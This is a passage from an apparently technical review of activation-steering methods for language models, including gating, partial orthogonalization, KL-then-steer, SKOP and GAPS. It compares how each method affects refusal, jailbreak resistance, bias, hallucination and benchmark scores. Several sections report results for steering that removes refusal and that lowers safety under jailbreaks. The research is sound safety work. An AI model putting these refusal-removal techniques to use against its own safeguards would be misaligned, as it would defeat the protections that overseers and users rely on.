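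The filter also misses many side effects. The benchmark's main results, including the large changes in social behaviors after removing refusal, all come from filtered settings. The filter checks one token per prompt and averages the divergence across prompts, so a vector with a divergence of 4 on two prompts in a hundred and almost none on the others would average 0.08 and be accepted. It also uses harmless instructions from Alpaca, which provide little evidence of how the model will respond to harmful ones.

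### Steering only some prompts

A filter fixes one setting for every prompt. Gating decides for each prompt whether to steer at all. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a version known as CAST. It uses a second vector c, the condition vector, to recognize the prompts that need steering. If h is the prompt's activation at the layer where the check takes place, then

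x′ = x + αv if cos(h, c) > θ, and x′ = x otherwise

The developer has to choose the layer for the check, the threshold θ, and whether to steer above or below it. Lee and colleagues report that the method is highly sensitive to these choices. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses CAST as a baseline, searching the first 15 layers for the best combination and running the check only while the model processes the prompt.

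Siu and colleagues replaced their KL filter with a gate of this kind. Gated steering removed refusal about as well as unfiltered steering. Its attack success rate on the validation prompts was within 0.6 points of the unfiltered rate for every model and method, and entanglement stayed close to the level with the KL filter. For hallucination, gating was usually the most effective of the three approaches and added only a little entanglement.

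Gating worked poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues say the gate opens too often because bias prompts resemble the Alpaca instructions they used to calibrate it. Their calibration scores only partly support this explanation, because the gates recognized implicit-bias prompts at least as well as hallucination prompts. Average F1 scores for recognizing target prompts were 0.97 for refusal, 0.90 for implicit bias, 0.89 for intrinsic hallucination and 0.83 for extrinsic hallucination.

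Prompt format might be part of the problem. The implicit-bias prompts are multiple-choice questions and the Alpaca prompts are open instructions, so a gate could tell them apart by the answer options alone. If it did, it would also open on the benchmark's other multiple-choice tests.

Gates also opened on the wrong prompts when steering had other targets. Gated steering against intrinsic hallucination still made Llama 3.1 8B answer more harmful requests, show far more explicit bias and do worse on moral dilemmas. A closed gate leaves the model unchanged, so the gate must have opened on some of those prompts.

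Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with general ability. Llama 3.1 8B solved 75.2 percent of GSM8K problems without steering, 41.8 percent with CAST, and 14.0 percent with CAA. But CAST achieved only 32 to 54 percent of CAA's gain on the four target behaviors, so weaker steering may explain part of its advantage.

### Removing the overlap with justified refusal

Gating is difficult when the prompts that need steering look like those that don't, as with over-refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, introduced partial orthogonalization for this case. It edits the vector instead of sorting the prompts:

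1. Average the activations over 128 harmful requests, 128 harmless ones, and 128 harmless ones that sound harmful and that the model tends to refuse.
2. Subtract the harmless average from each of the other two. This gives a direction t for justified refusal, scaled to length 1, and a vector w for mistaken refusal.
3. Remove some or all of the overlap: w′ = w − λ (t · w) t.
4. Repeat for different layers and token positions, discard candidates with a KL divergence above 0.2 on the first token, and keep the one whose removal best reduces mistaken refusals.
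5. Ablate the chosen direction.

With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to t, so ablating w′ leaves the activation's component along t unchanged, at least at the layer where both directions were computed. A smaller λ leaves more of the original vector and makes the model more willing to answer ambiguous requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head.

The edit made a large difference in Llama 2 7B. Without steering, the model answered 2.3 percent of harmful requests and 14.8 percent of a difficult set of harmless ones. Ablating the unedited vector raised these shares to 46.1 percent for harmful requests and 100 percent for harmless ones, while ablating the edited vector raised them to 3.1 and 65.6 percent.

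Wang and colleagues tested the edited vector on five Gemma and Llama models. With the vector, the share of difficult harmless requests that the models answered rose by 13 to 51 percentage points, while compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose by at most 2 points. No MMLU or ARC score fell by more than 1.1 points. The harmful requests did not include jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé added the jailbreaks. The next table compares partial orthogonalization with ordinary difference in means in their over-refusal experiment. Each cell gives the change from the unsteered model, first for difference in means and then for partial orthogonalization, on a scale from 0 to 1.

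| Model | Harder harmless prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.15, +0.57 | −0.04, −0.03 | −0.28, −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.34, +0.35 | −0.02, +0.05 | −0.16, −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.31, +0.28 | −0.08, +0.01 | −0.15, −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.19, +0.20 | +0.04, +0.04 | −0.16, −0.10 |

Partial orthogonalization reduced safety under jailbreaks less than difference in means did in every model, but on average it avoided only about a quarter of the loss. Some of this improvement may come from a weaker target effect. On the easier harmless prompts, partial orthogonalization produced a smaller gain than difference in means in three of the four models, and in Gemma the gain was half as large (0.09 instead of 0.18).

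The method seems to protect mainly the behavior shown in its examples. Those examples use plain harmful requests to show when refusal is justified, but jailbroken requests have activations closer to those of harmless requests. This also fits the finding that most of a vector's effect on safety remains after its refusal component is removed.

In the hallucination experiment, partial orthogonalization had almost no advantage over difference in means. When the passage was irrelevant, accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.22 with partial orthogonalization and by 0.13 to 0.21 with difference in means.

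### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, changed the model instead of the vector. They wanted to steer only suspicious prompts, but expected any classifier to make mistakes, so they trained the model to behave normally if someone steered it on an ordinary prompt by accident. Their method, KL-then-steer, has three steps:

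1. Build many steering vectors by contrasting sentences about concepts such as crime or anger with sentences about harmless ones such as tennis.
2. Fine-tune the model on ordinary questions while adding one of these vectors at a random strength, positive or negative. Leave some batches unsteered. The training minimizes the KL divergence between the steered model's predictions and those of the original, unsteered model.
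3. Steer the fine-tuned model with the vector for the intended behavior.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks after such training, even though the training could have taught the model to ignore every vector. They attribute this to how different the training questions were from jailbreaks.

The best version of the method reduced successful jailbreaks of Llama 2 7B by 44 percent. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades for helpfulness, fell by only 1.5 percent. Without the training, steering strongly enough to improve safety could lower the score by about one point on the test's ten-point scale.

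The benefit carried over to a vector against sycophancy. At the same steering strength, the trained model chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original model did, and chose the correct answer more often. This result is encouraging because the training did not target sycophancy, though the experiments covered only one model.

This protection requires fine-tuning, which gives up one of the main advantages of steering. The protection may also be narrow. The training penalizes changes on ordinary questions, so it may do little to keep the model refusing harmful requests when someone steers it toward, say, a different writing style.

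### Protecting attention

Later methods mostly leave the model's weights alone and make the intervention more selective. The edited query vectors from Luo and colleagues, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on math and science questions, come from a method called SKOP. It works separately on each attention head:

1. Run the unsteered model on a few hundred benchmark questions. Find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80 percent of the head's attention, and treat the rest as unimportant.
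2. Compute the differences between the key vectors of important and unimportant tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90 percent of their total squared length.
3. Remove the steering vector's components along those directions.
4. Use the edited vector only in the 20 percent of heads where steering would most disturb the balance between important and unimportant tokens. The other heads keep the original vector.

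For the last step, each head receives a risk score

R = rᵀ Σ r / |r|²

where r is the steering vector and Σ is the average of (kᵢ − kⱼ)(kᵢ − kⱼ)ᵀ over pairs of an important token i and an unimportant token j. The score is high when the vector points along the differences that separate the two groups.

A simpler version that tried to stop steering from moving attention between any tokens largely removed the target effect along with the damage. SKOP allows attention to move within each group, and Luo and colleagues suggest that movement among the important tokens preserves most of the steering effect, though they haven't tested this directly.

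SKOP also helps outside math and science. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a test of following exact instructions was 26.2 percent without steering, 11.5 percent with ordinary query steering and 25.0 percent with SKOP. On a test of finding a fact in 16,000-token texts, SKOP raised accuracy from 72.6 to 88.2 percent. It also raised the share of replies in quotation marks, the target behavior, from 36.4 to 71.6 percent.

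Steering still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 8.6 points relative to the unsteered model. Results for a Gemma model were similar. However, SKOP applies only to query steering, not to vectors added to the residual stream.

### Steering only some coordinates

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) works in the residual stream. Even gated methods add the whole vector once the gate opens, so GAPS adds two further checks for each coordinate (each of the numbers that make up an activation).

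One check, done in advance, permanently excludes any coordinate whose values don't differ reliably between desired and undesired examples. The check measures this difference as the probability that a random undesired example has a higher value on that coordinate than a random desired one. With 700 examples of each kind, a coordinate stays in use only if this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

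For the other check, GAPS fits one bell curve to each coordinate's values in the desired examples and another to its values in the undesired examples. At every generated token, it steers a coordinate only if the current value is more likely under the undesired curve. It leaves the other coordinates unchanged, which should keep the activation closer to its usual range.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods by the lowest rate of toxic text each achieved with perplexity rising by at most 5 percent and the MMLU score falling by at most 3 percent. They added GAPS to CAST and to DSAS. DSAS is a gate that varies the steering strength with the estimated strength of the unwanted behavior.

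| Model | Unsteered | CAST | CAST with GAPS | DSAS | DSAS with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.52% | 3.70% | 2.14% | 3.52% | 0.48% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.42% | 3.56% | 2.12% | 4.06% | 2.32% |

Most of the gain came from the check at every token. With DSAS in Gemma, that check alone reduced toxicity to 1.26 percent. GAPS also helped when the aim was to stop the models from mentioning everyday concepts such as babies or football, though it helped less in Qwen.

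These are the best results from a range of strengths, and the paper doesn't report retesting the chosen strengths on new prompts. Raj's retests suggest that some of them would exceed the limits. A low toxicity rate also doesn't show how the model avoided toxic text. It could have become more polite, but it could also have refused more often or changed the subject.

### What the tests covered

The table shows which off-target effects researchers measured for each method in the experiments above.

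| Method | Model families | Other safety behaviors tested | General ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL filter | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviors, truthfulness, moral judgment | Reasoning |
| Gating | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Same as for the KL filter | Reasoning |
| Partial orthogonalization | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Refusal of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks | Knowledge, math, science, fluency |
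| KL-then-steer | Llama | Truthfulness, when steering against sycophancy | Helpfulness in conversation |
| SKOP | Gemma, Llama | None in the main experiments | Instructions, science, common sense, math, long texts |
| GAPS | Gemma, Qwen | None | Knowledge, fluency |

SKOP and GAPS may also protect safety behaviors, since both make smaller changes to the model, but their ability scores are poor evidence for this. When Siu and colleagues removed refusal, social behaviors changed far more than reasoning, so a method could preserve nearly all of a model's reasoning and still allow large changes in its other behaviors.

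Luo and colleagues did not test whether SKOP also reduces the effect of one behavior's vector on the other behaviors. They steered Llama toward power-seeking, wealth-seeking, acceptance of correction and truthfulness, and had a test for each, so they could have checked this with little extra work by scoring every steered model on all four tests.

Steering only the first few tokens, as in *One Token Can Be Enough*, especially needs to be tested on harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues traced the loss of refusal to the first few words of the reply, so this method may concentrate the steering where refusal is most easily lost.
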